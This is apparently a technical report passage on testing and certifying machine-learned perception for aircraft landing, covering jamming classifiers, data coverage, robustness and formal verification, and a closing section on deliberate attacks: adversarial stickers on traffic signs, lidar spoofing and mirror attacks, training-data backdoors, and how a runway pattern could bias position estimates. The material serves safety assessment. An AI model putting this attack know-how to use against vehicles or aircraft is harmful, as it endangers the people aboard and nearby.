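1. It takes a short block of samples and runs an adaptive notch filter over it. After each sample, the filter adjusts its frequency to reduce the power that gets through, so it follows a strong tone.
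2. It discards the filtered signal and keeps only the record of the frequencies the filter followed.
3. It reduces this record to a few numbers, such as the average frequency, its variance and its slope over time, and adds the signal's energy and features of its spectrum.
4. A series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, assigns the block to one of seven classes: no interference, steady tone, pulsed tone, frequency sweep, broadband pulse, broadband noise or modulated narrowband signal.

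A steady tone gives a flat line, a sweep gives a ramp, and noise makes the filter wander. The filter cannot follow several tones at once. It wanders the same way for wideband noise as for an undisturbed signal, so only the energy distinguishes the two. Energy readings depend on the receiver's amplifier settings, so a threshold learned on one receiver could easily be wrong on another.

Spoofing is not among the seven classes. A convincing false satellite signal is also too weak to change the total energy much, so a detector of this kind would probably report no interference. The landing aircraft would need a separate check for spoofing.

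### Training data and unfamiliar conditions

Training requires many labelled examples of interference, but the ban on transmissions makes real ones scarce, so many developers simulate them. *GAC-KAN* (2026) describes a classifier for consumer devices that turns each millisecond of signal into an image of its frequencies over time. Its data set has 56,000 simulated samples in seven classes, with interference ranging from 25 dB below the noise to 10 dB above it. The developers used 70% of the samples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

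The test samples come from the same simulator as the training samples, so a high score is weak evidence of performance with other receivers or real jammers. The range of interference powers is also narrow for an aircraft. If the noise bandwidth equals the 20 MHz sampling rate, the strongest interference in the set corresponds to about −118 dBW in the landing aircraft's receiver, below the peak of −110 dBW around the Baltic.

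The test set is too small to establish a useful false alarm rate. An even split leaves about 1,200 test samples without interference. Even if the classifier got all of them right, its false alarm rate could still be 0.25% per sample, or 2.5 false alarms a second if it checked every millisecond. A practical detector would combine many samples before issuing a warning, but this helps less when successive errors have the same cause.

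Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. With seven equally common classes, a classifier that is 96% accurate might make all its errors on undisturbed signals and raise a false alarm on 28% of them. Confusing two types of jamming is less serious, since the classifier still detects the jamming. Test results should therefore show the errors for each class and power level separately.

In *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025) examined interference classification outside the laboratory, collecting data at two German highway sites, in indoor test halls and in the Austrian Alps. The data differed in jammers, sensors, antennas, distances, satellite positions and surroundings, including reflections. To expose these differences, they compared 20 supervised classifiers, training and testing them across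 the different sets of raw signal recordings. They also compared 29 methods of detecting outliers and 24 methods of adapting a model to new data.

A change between training and test data commonly reduces performance. The size of the loss depends on the receiver, place and jammer, so a figure measured on a highway could not replace a test for the landing aircraft. The developer should measure the loss by withholding all data from one receiver model during training and then testing on it, and repeating this for one location and one type of interference. The detector cannot correctly label a type of interference it never learned, so that last test should measure how often it reports no interference.

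Adaptation can reduce the amount of labelled data needed to move a model to a new place. *Multimodal-to-Text Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models Using Feature Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for highway monitoring stations that needs labels for less than 5% of the data. The adapted model still needs testing again, with just as many labelled test cases.

For a first version of the landing aircraft, it would be sensible to let a learned detector choose the countermeasure against jamming, but not decide alone whether the satellite position is safe to use. If the detector chooses the wrong filter, the aircraft may lose satellite reception, but it already has a fallback for that. If the detector's report of "no interference" could override the other checks, a single misclassification could lead to misleading guidance.

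## Testing learned perception in adverse conditions

Bad weather in a camera image has no single scale, unlike the power of a jamming signal, which a radio laboratory can set to within a decibel. The developer of the runway detector therefore needs several kinds of test and normally starts with the cheapest. The developer checks that the data cover the ODD, measures performance on images held back from training, adds controlled disturbances to those images, and runs the whole system in simulation. Testing then moves to the aircraft's own computer and finally to flight. Together, these tests provide evidence for EASA's stability and robustness objectives.

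Valentin and colleagues observe that developers often rely mainly on held-out images. Under DO-178C, testing is only one part of verification, because it cannot show the absence of errors.

### Checking that the data cover the ODD

EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. If the developer of the landing camera splits each of six parameters into five ranges, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. A set of 110,000 images would average about seven per box, but pilots mostly fly approaches of about 3° in good weather, so many boxes could be empty.

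A data set can be complete without being representative. It is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in it as often as they do in service. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of approaches at five glide angles, and the detector fails on 2% of approaches at 8° and 0.1% at the other four. The average failure rate in the test is 0.48%, but if only 1 real approach in 1,000 is at 8°, the rate in service is about 0.1%. Testing each angle equally makes the weakness at 8° easier to find, but the developer has to reweight the results by how often each angle occurs in service before using them in the safety budget.

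For simple parameters such as brightness, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA warns that such parameters may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background. A data set could fill all 15,625 boxes and still contain no runway beside a solar farm. EASA also describes a function, related to the OOD detectors used in flight, that estimates whether a data set comes from the expected distribution.

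### Covering every pair of conditions

Testing every combination of conditions is expensive, especially in flight. Pairwise testing, a method from conventional software, reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from two different parameters appear together in at least one test. It is based on the assumption that most failures need only one or two unusual conditions.

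The levels below are illustrative. The last column gives a rule for choosing them.

| Parameter | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (nautical miles) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | a |
| Glide angle | 2.5° | 3° | 4.5° | 6° | 8° | b |
| Runway width (metres) | 18 | 23 | 30 | 38 | 45 | a + b |
| Sun above horizon | 5° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | a + 2b |
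| Lens area under drops | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | a + 3b |
| Heading from runway | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° | a + 4b |

The developer lets a and b each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 tests. In each test, a parameter's level is the remainder when the value of its rule is divided by 5. For example, with a = 1 and b = 4, the rule for runway width gives 5, so the level is 0 and the runway is 18 metres wide.

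Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 375 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them. No combination appears twice, because the levels of any two parameters determine a and b and therefore the whole test. So the 25 tests cover all 375 exactly once.

Six parameters also form 20 triples with 125 combinations each. The 25 tests cover 20 × 25 = 500 of these 2,500 combinations, or a fifth. They miss, for example, an 8° approach to an 18-metre runway with the sun 5° above the horizon. The only test that combines the steep approach with the narrow runway (a = 1, b = 4) has the sun at 60°. If the detector fails only when all three conditions coincide, these tests will not reveal it. A similar rule with three letters covers all 2,500 combinations in 125 tests, which is still less than 1% of the full set, so there is little reason to stop at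 pairs in simulation.

Testing every pair still leaves gaps. The detector might fail at a glide angle of 7°, between two tested levels, or because of something absent from the table, such as snow beside the runway. If one of the 25 tests cannot be flown, 15 pairs go untested. The results also provide little evidence about the failure rate. Even if the 25 tests were a random sample of approaches, passing all of them would support only a claim that the rate is below about 11%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 approaches. The developer could reach that number by simulating 120 different approaches for each of the 25 combinations, but the claim would apply only to that mixture of conditions in the simulator.

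### Measuring performance on held-out data

Test images must differ enough from the training images to show how the detector performs at a new runway. Successive images from one approach are nearly identical, so if the developer splits the images at random between training and testing, almost every test image closely resembles a training image.

Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes how a NASA group found that this problem in video led to great overconfidence in a classifier's accuracy. The group divided the video into training and test blocks and discarded the images at the edges of the test blocks. It also built a series of test sets that were progressively less like the training data, to see how far conditions could change before performance fell. A runway detector needs a stricter split, with different airports in the training and test sets.

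In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) produced about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports and reserved about half the airports for testing. The images cover approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold. In the first of three stages, the detector draws a box around each runway. The second would find the corners inside the box, and the third would compute the aircraft's position.

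The usual score for such a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses runways or reports false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, exceeds a threshold. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.812 at a threshold of 0.75.

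The first score is very high, but its threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass. At 0.75, it can be off by a seventh of its width. Neither score measures how often the complete system would give misleading guidance, because the second stage might correct an inaccurate box or fail on an accurate one. The developer also has to measure the error in the aircraft's position.

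Bougacha and colleagues also tested runways just outside the ODD, where at least one parameter exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. The detector found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways, although it had not been trained to detect them. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808. On the strict ODD test, its overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.627, mainly because the scoring counted runways outside the ODD as false detections. Both detectors found runways outside the ODD, so the landing system needs a separate check that the aircraft is inside its ODD.

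Held-out data can also provide a safety margin for each box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies a method that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer runs the detector on a set of calibration images, for example 999.
2. For each image, the developer calculates how much the detected box would have to grow to contain the whole runway.
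3. The developer sorts these 999 values and takes the 990th.
4. In service, the system enlarges every box by that amount.

On average, at least 99% of the enlarged boxes will contain the runway, whatever network the detector uses. This guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images, so a margin calibrated in sunshine may not be enough in rain. Even when the conditions match, the failures may all come from one airport.

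In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025) train a network to report an uncertainty with each runway point and check whether that uncertainty is calibrated. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% should lie within two reported standard deviations. For the landing camera, the developer should repeat this check separately in rain, haze and low sun. A network that becomes less accurate in rain may still be usable if its reported uncertainty grows enough, but if the uncertainty stays small, the filter will give its measurements too much weight.

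### Adding controlled disturbances

Bad weather is rare in most data sets, so developers also alter clear images to simulate it. By comparing the detector's output on the original and altered images, they can measure how far the disturbance alone moved each detected corner. The disturbance levels below are examples for the landing camera.

| Disturbance | How to apply it | Example level |
|---|---|---|
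| Sensor noise | Add random values, with the spread measured at each brightness | Standard deviation of 4 grey levels |
| Motion blur | Average the image along the direction of movement | 1.7 pixels, from a 10° per second rotation during a 5-millisecond exposure |
| Haze or fog | Fade each pixel towards the brightness of the sky, according to distance | Visibility of 4 km |
| Glare | Add brightness and cut off values above 255 | 80 grey levels |
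| Drops or dirt | Film through a wet or dirty cover | 10% of the lens area |

A standard model of haze gives the brightness of a pixel as

$$I' = tI + (1-t)A, \qquad t = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

where I is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. The ODD permits a visibility of 4 km. At 2 nautical miles, t is then about 0.06, so runway markings that are 100 grey levels brighter than the asphalt in clear air are only 6 levels brighter in the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels could hide much of that difference, even if the detector passes the noise test in clear air and the haze test without noise. The developer therefore has to test the two together.

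Glare does the most harm where it saturates the image. Suppose the asphalt has a brightness of 90 and the markings 200, on a scale that ends at 255. If glare adds 80, the asphalt rises to 170 but the markings stop at 255, so the difference shrinks from 110 to 85. If glare adds 165, both reach 255 and the markings vanish, and no later processing can recover them.

A raindrop on the lens stays in the same part of the image while the runway slowly moves behind it. The drop may shift the detected position of a runway corner in the same direction for dozens of images in a row, and the filter is likely to accept such a steady error. The developer should therefore test the effect of drops over whole approaches rather than on single images. Filming through a wet cover reproduces how real drops bend light and go out of focus, although computer-generated drops are convenient.

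The developer should increase each disturbance in steps until the detector fails. A detector that works at a visibility of 4 km and fails at 3.9 km passes a test at 4 km but has almost no margin. Using a different haze generator for testing than for training also helps, since a network can learn the peculiarities of the generator it was trained on.

### What a formal verifier can prove

The formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 consider every image in a defined region instead of a sample of altered ones. For a network f and an image x, local robustness usually means

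$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert_\infty \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x'$$

If no pixel in image x′ differs from the same pixel in image x by more than ε, no output may change by more than the tolerance τ. The limits used earlier for the runway detector are 2 grey levels for ε and 0.1 pixels for τ.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an image within ε of x that moves a corner too far. If it finds one, the property is false, and the developer can inspect the image. If it shows that none can exist, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time first, it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

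A very small network shows how a proof works. Its input x is a change in brightness between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their sum is the output y, the movement of a corner. The verifier must prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. It first calculates a range for each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so y could be as high as 2. This does not prove the property.
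2. It then splits the problem. If x is positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1.
3. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is again at most 1.
4. Both cases stay below 1.5, so the property holds for every x in the range.

The first calculation was too pessimistic because it allowed both neurons to be active at once, which is impossible. Splitting removes this error, but 50 neurons that might be on or off can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Modern verifiers calculate much tighter ranges, so they need to split far fewer neurons.

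*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between current tools. Eight teams submitted tools, one of which withdrew, and the contest used 25 benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast calculation of ranges on a graphics processor with splitting.

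Sources differ widely on how large a network verifiers can handle. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit for formal verification at a few thousand neurons. That is too low as a general rule, because teams in the 2025 competition entered a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though they may not have been able to answer most of its questions. Difficulty also depends on ε, because a larger ε leaves more neurons undecided and therefore more cases to check.

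Formal verification of networks that process runway images is still limited in practice. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses changes of viewpoint, which a few camera parameters can describe. It uses runway images of only 32 by 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. The network classifies whether a runway is visible, not where its corners are, and the data exclude runways of intermediate size. A distant runway 7 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image would be about a fifth of a pixel wide at this resolution. Bougacha and colleagues mention that Kouvaros and others apply formal verification to networks that locate points on the runway, which is closer to the landing camera's task.

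A proof around one clear image covers very little fog. For example, an asphalt pixel at a distance of 1 km might have a brightness of 40 without haze. In haze with a brightness of 200 and a visibility of 4 km, the model above raises it to about 124, a change of 84 grey levels. A proof for ε = 2 covers this pixel only when visibility is above roughly 240 km, in air that most people would call perfectly clear.

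Setting ε to 84 would make the region too large. It would contain every image in which each pixel changes independently by up to 84 levels, including some where the runway has disappeared or a false one has appeared beside it. No useful detector should give the same answer for all of them. It makes more sense to give the verifier the haze formula and let only the visibility vary. A proof would then cover every visibility between two limits, but only for the image being tested and for haze as uniform as the formula assumes, and real fog is often patchy.

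### The MLEAP project

The largest European study of these methods for aviation is MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money, according to EASA (2024). Airbus Protect, the French measurement institute LNE and the formal-methods company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives on data, generalisation and robustness.

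The project tested methods first on small public data sets and then on three aviation applications. The first transcribed air traffic control speech, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise and accents. The second searched photographs of aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third used neural networks to replace the large decision tables of a collision avoidance system for drones. None of the three was a landing camera, so the results apply to landing cameras only indirectly.

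In the final report of the MLEAP project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. No tool they tested could isolate even some of these factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. Bounds on generalisation were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. They also question what 95% accuracy means if the developer doesn't know how the 5% of errors are distributed.

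The consortium compared three groups of methods for assessing robustness. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, statistical methods measure performance on test data, and formal methods attempt a proof of robustness.

| Use | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical methods |
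| Scaling up | Needs people | Possible through sampling | Possible locally |

These are judgements of suitability, not measured success rates. The recommendation to combine methods is sound, since each has a different weakness.

EASA used the project's first findings in Issue 2. In its *Artificial Intelligence* notice on the final report, the agency said the rest would support its rulemaking and its work on the industry standard. That rulemaking has since produced NPA 2025-07.

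### How far simulated images stand in for real ones

EASA prefers real-world test data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. Developers often have to rely much more heavily on simulation because few images from real approaches are public.

Bougacha and colleagues measured how well runway detectors transfer between synthetic images from three sources of satellite imagery (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). They trained eleven detectors with the same design: five on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the others, which suggests that it had learned how that program draws runways. Detectors trained on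 ArcGIS and Bing Maps transferred reasonably well to each other's images, probably because both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain.

Results from a single simulator are therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when the test airports are new to the detector. Using several simulators reduces dependence on any one. But all five might share a fault, such as unnaturally clean runways, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

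The researchers started with 300 airports and dropped 40 because the satellite images were poor. They planned about 30,000 synthetic images per source, but after quality checks they kept about 18,000 from Bing Maps and 26,000 from Flight Simulator. The rejected images included some with badly degraded markings and some with the camera inside a hillside. Removing them was right because the faults came from the imagery, but it may make the test easier, since mountain airfields and worn markings are among the cases a developer most needs to test.

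The position of the same runway also differs between the five sources, typically by a few metres. With the image size and field of view used for LARD 2.0, an offset of 3 metres moves a corner by about 9 pixels at 280 metres and by less than half a pixel at 6,000 metres. The researchers therefore measured the corners separately for each source. A developer who skipped this step could mistake an error in the labels for an error in the detector.

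Adverse weather is the largest gap. Bougacha and colleagues used only clear conditions because some of their sources cannot simulate night or bad weather, and they left both for later work. The landing study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also excludes these conditions. Recent research on runway detection gives developers good methods for splitting data and comparing simulators, but little evidence about rain, haze or glare.

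To compare the landing camera's simulated and real performance, the developer can record real approaches and recreate each one in the simulator with the same position, runway, time and weather. Suppose the detector fails on 9 of 300 real approaches and on 2 of the simulated copies. The simulated failure rate is too low by a factor of 4.5, although with so few failures the true factor could be quite different. If the simulated failures also occur on different approaches from the real ones, the simulator is not reproducing the causes of failure, and multiplying its results by 4.5 would not make them reliable. The developer should repeat the comparison for each kind of weather, since a simulator may reproduce sunlight well and raindrops badly.

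Simulation can show whether small errors die out or grow, which recorded images can't do because their flight path is fixed. In a simulator, an error in locating a runway corner changes the guidance, the pilot or autopilot responds, and the next image shows the runway from a different place. Brat also describes AdaStress, a NASA program that searches a simulation for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. It can find rare failures much faster than random runs, but because it searches for them deliberately, the share of its runs that fail does not measure the system's failure rate.

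### From the aircraft's computer to flight

Running the same images on the aircraft's own computer shows whether conversion has changed the outputs and also tests timing. At 20 images a second, the computer has 50 milliseconds for each. If it slows down when hot and a result arrives a tenth of a second late, an aircraft at 70 knots has flown another 3.6 metres. The developer should run these tests at the highest permitted temperature, with all the other software active. Pointing the real camera at a screen adds the lens and sensor to the test, though a screen cannot reproduce the brightness of the sun.

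The best-documented flight tests of a learned landing aid come from EASA's joint study with Daedalean, published in 2020, and the FAA's project with the company, which flew eighteen approaches soon afterwards. EASA's account in Issue 2 describes careful work on the data. People marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and others checked samples of the labels. Separate groups prepared the training and test data, and the developers had no access to the test set. In flight, the team compared the position estimated from the camera with GPS and, where available, the airport's instrument landing system.

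There was less evidence of robustness. EASA refers to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and to an analysis of how network errors affect the computed position. A saliency map can show that the network relies on the runway edges rather than a nearby road, but not how far the predicted corners shift in rain. The projects also did not set out complete system requirements, as a real application would have to.

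Bougacha and colleagues took their three-stage design directly from Daedalean's, and they released their data and models so that others could repeat the tests. Earlier projects rarely released theirs, which made it hard to tell whether one runway detector was better than another or had merely been tested on easier images.

A flight campaign for the landing camera could start from the 25 combinations in the pairwise plan, but the crew cannot control the rain or the sun's position. The team would have to wait for suitable days, choose airfields with the right runway widths, and use simulation for combinations that never occur or are too dangerous to fly. A carmaker has an easier task, because it can spray water over a test track and repeat the same drive dozens of times in a day. On every flight, the aircraft should record the raw images as well as the detector's output. The developer can then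 test the next version of the network on images from the whole campaign without flying again, provided nobody has used those images to improve the detector.

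## Assessing deliberate attacks on perception and sensor fusion

Tests in rain and low sun do not cover deliberate attacks, so the developer of the landing camera needs a separate assessment, which can follow six steps:

1. Describe the attacker's access to the aircraft and knowledge of its systems.
2. List the inputs that the attacker can reach.
3. Rate how feasible each attack is.
4. Measure its effect on the learned component.
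5. Follow the effect through tracking and sensor fusion to the aircraft's path.
6. Grade the harm on the same scale as an ordinary failure.

Most published experiments measure an attack's effect only on the learned component. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 on a system that combined sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar imbalance in 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles. The gap also matters legally. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the Act regulates whole systems, while machine learning research mostly concerns models.

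### The attacker and the inputs within reach

A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights, a grey-box attacker has part of this information, and a black-box attacker has none of it. A black-box attacker can still develop an attack against a similar public network and try it on the real system. The attack "transfers" if it works on both.

Somebody on the ground near the approach path can change the scene that the landing camera films, shine light into its lens and transmit to the satellite antenna. Somebody in the hangar can also reach the lens and the runway database, and a supplier's employee may be able to change the training images. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers planting a backdoor in a lidar detector through its training data, and sound waves producing false readings in small accelerometers and gyroscopes. The sound source has to be close to the sensor and well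 aligned with it, so this attack is hard to carry out on an aircraft in flight.

An attacker who spoofs satellite navigation signals often needs to know the target's position, route and destination, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). The attacker may find these hard to learn if the target is a private car. But a landing aircraft follows a predictable path to a known runway and often broadcasts its position, so assessors should assume that the attacker knows all three.

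A label such as "lidar spoofing" is too broad to rate. Zhang and colleagues describe each attack by the size of the error, how close to the vehicle it appears, how many successive measurements it affects and how precisely the attacker can control it. For lidar, *Navigating Threats* (2024) adds the number of false points, the attacker's control over their distance and shape, and whether the attack works on a moving vehicle.

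### How security standards rate feasibility

In aviation, ED-202A sets out the security process for certification and ED-203A provides methods for carrying it out. Analysts identify how an attack could harm the aircraft, grade the harm using the severity classes used for failures, and judge how difficult the attack would be given the aircraft's protection. Attacks with more severe outcomes must be more difficult to carry out.

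ED-202A covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. A false satellite signal probably meets this definition, but a printed pattern beside the runway is harder to classify because it is a physical object that causes harm through sensor data. The developer and the authority should agree at an early stage which assessment covers such patterns.

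The road vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 has a more explicit scale. One of its methods gives each attack points for five kinds of difficulty, and an annex suggests values. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies these values to the landing aircraft, using illustrative scores.

| Difficulty | Bright light into the lens | Slow satellite spoofing | Pattern tailored to the network | The same pattern after publication |
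|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 0 (a day) | 4 (a month) | 17 (six months) | 1 (a week) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 7 (confidential) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
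| Total | 4 | 18 | 38 | 12 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low | High |

A small change in judgement can greatly change the rating. If the analyst expects the spoofing to take five weeks to prepare instead of four, the preparation score rises from 4 to 17 and the rating falls from medium to very low. Analysts should therefore record the reason for each score and check whether a neighbouring value would change the rating.

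UN Regulation 155 has no scale of its own, so manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to rate the risks.

None of these documents explains how to rate an attack that fools a network in 3% of images, or how much keeping a network secret protects it when attacks developed on public networks can also work against it. Flaws are also harder to fix in a neural network, which may need retraining, than in conventional software, where changing a few lines of code is often enough. EUROCAE's draft report on information security for AI-based aviation systems may fill some of these gaps, but its stated purpose is to assess concerns, so it is unlikely to provide a complete method.

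### Altered signs and markings

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful camera experiment, which used cars that anyone can buy to test stickers that hide traffic signs from neural networks. The team reproduced three published attacks, developed each on two public detectors and drove four popular car models towards the altered signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one did both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type. The team tested each combination three times, at about 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

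The stickers worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against stop sign recognition in the same car, and had no effect in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The transfer rates reported in those papers were also poor predictors of which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in every combination, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled one car three times out of three.

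Three runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing in all three runs, and one that works 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all three.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If there are k such moments and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability q, then

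$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^k, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A hiding attack that must work at each of ten moments, with a 90% chance each time, succeeds overall only 35% of the time. A false sign has to work only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance overall. These figures treat successive images as independent, which they are not, so the real difference is probably smaller. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, some published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the network.

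Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

The same reasoning applies to the landing camera if its software tracks a runway from image to image. Tracking helps when something briefly hides the runway, but it can also prolong the effect of a false runway that appears in only a few images. The developer should measure both effects over whole approaches.

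In earlier experiments, researchers misled lane detection with patches on the road and cast false images with projectors. They also used projected light to make drones with downward-facing cameras drift, mainly indoors or at low altitude.

### False lidar returns

An attacker who fires a laser at a lidar can add points where nothing exists or overwrite the echoes from a real object. Before 2025, researchers had demonstrated this only on targets that were stationary or moving at 5 km/h or less, and from no more than 15 metres away.

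In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that they had attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. They needed purpose-built tracking equipment to keep their laser on the sensor as the car approached. The attack hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. The car takes 5.4 seconds to cover those 90 metres, so the attack lasted long enough to affect the car's object tracking as well as single scans.

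Some newer lidars give their pulses a pattern, called a fingerprint, so that they can reject pulses from other lasers. Sato and colleagues developed a second attack against these sensors, using partial knowledge of the scan timing. It removed at least 96% of the points within a window 20° wide and 16° high. They report that the attack on the moving car succeeded completely until the car was 40 metres away. If the lidar recovered at that distance and the hidden object stood near the attacker, the car would have another 1.2 seconds before it had to brake.

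Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, which then failed to detect a car-sized object in front of it. According to the project's website, they ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The experiments therefore show that the attack can blind a sensor at 60 km/h and that a blinded system can drive into an obstacle, but no single test showed both.

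Lidar spoofing can also corrupt a car's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes tests on real ground vehicles in which false points caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. Such attacks often fail in cities and inside buildings, where many genuine features help the algorithm find the right match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeds considerably more often in these places by changing the false points over time. Developers should therefore not rely on a feature-rich environment for protection.

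Some attacks don't require the attacker to use a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's beams, making objects appear or disappear. This led to hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware. Fingerprinting the pulses is unlikely to help, because the returning pulses are the lidar's own. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes radio-frequency interference that disrupts a lidar's electronics even when the sensor has passed strict tests of electromagnetic compatibility. Those tests cover the ordinary electrical environment, but an attacker can target the frequencies that most affect a particular circuit.

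### Attacks on runway detection

There appears to be no published physical attack on a runway detector comparable to the road sign tests. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among the main challenges for such detectors. The lack of demonstrations is weak evidence of safety, because far more researchers have access to a car than to an aircraft with a learned landing aid.

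Geometry gives some protection because a pattern must be large to cover many pixels from a distance. With the example camera's focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object one metre wide covers only 1.3 pixels from 1,500 metres away, so a pattern 20 pixels across would have to be 15 metres wide. A camera on a 3° approach sees the ground at a shallow angle, so a pattern lying flat would also have to be almost 290 metres long to look square. Airport staff would probably notice a pattern of that size. At the end of the guidance range, 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, the pattern would still need to be about 5.6 metres wide and 106 metres long.

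A bright lamp doesn't need to be large, because it can saturate part of the image from a distance. But it gives the attacker little control over where the detector places the runway's corners, so the likely result is loss of guidance. An attacker who could alter the images digitally would not be limited by size, but would already have access to the aircraft's computers, where conventional security measures apply.

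Even a modest error could be serious if the attacker controlled it. At 1,500 metres, a 30-metre runway is 40 pixels wide. If a pattern made the detector report 35 pixels, a system that used width alone would compute a distance of 1,714 metres, which is 214 metres too far. On a 3° path, its height estimate would then be about 11 metres too high. The filter's gate in the earlier example rejects errors above about 13 metres, so it would accept this one. With a gain of 0.8, the first image would raise the filter's height estimate by 9 metres. Further images with the same error would push it past the 10-metre limit in a fraction of a second, and an aircraft that followed the estimate would fly too low.

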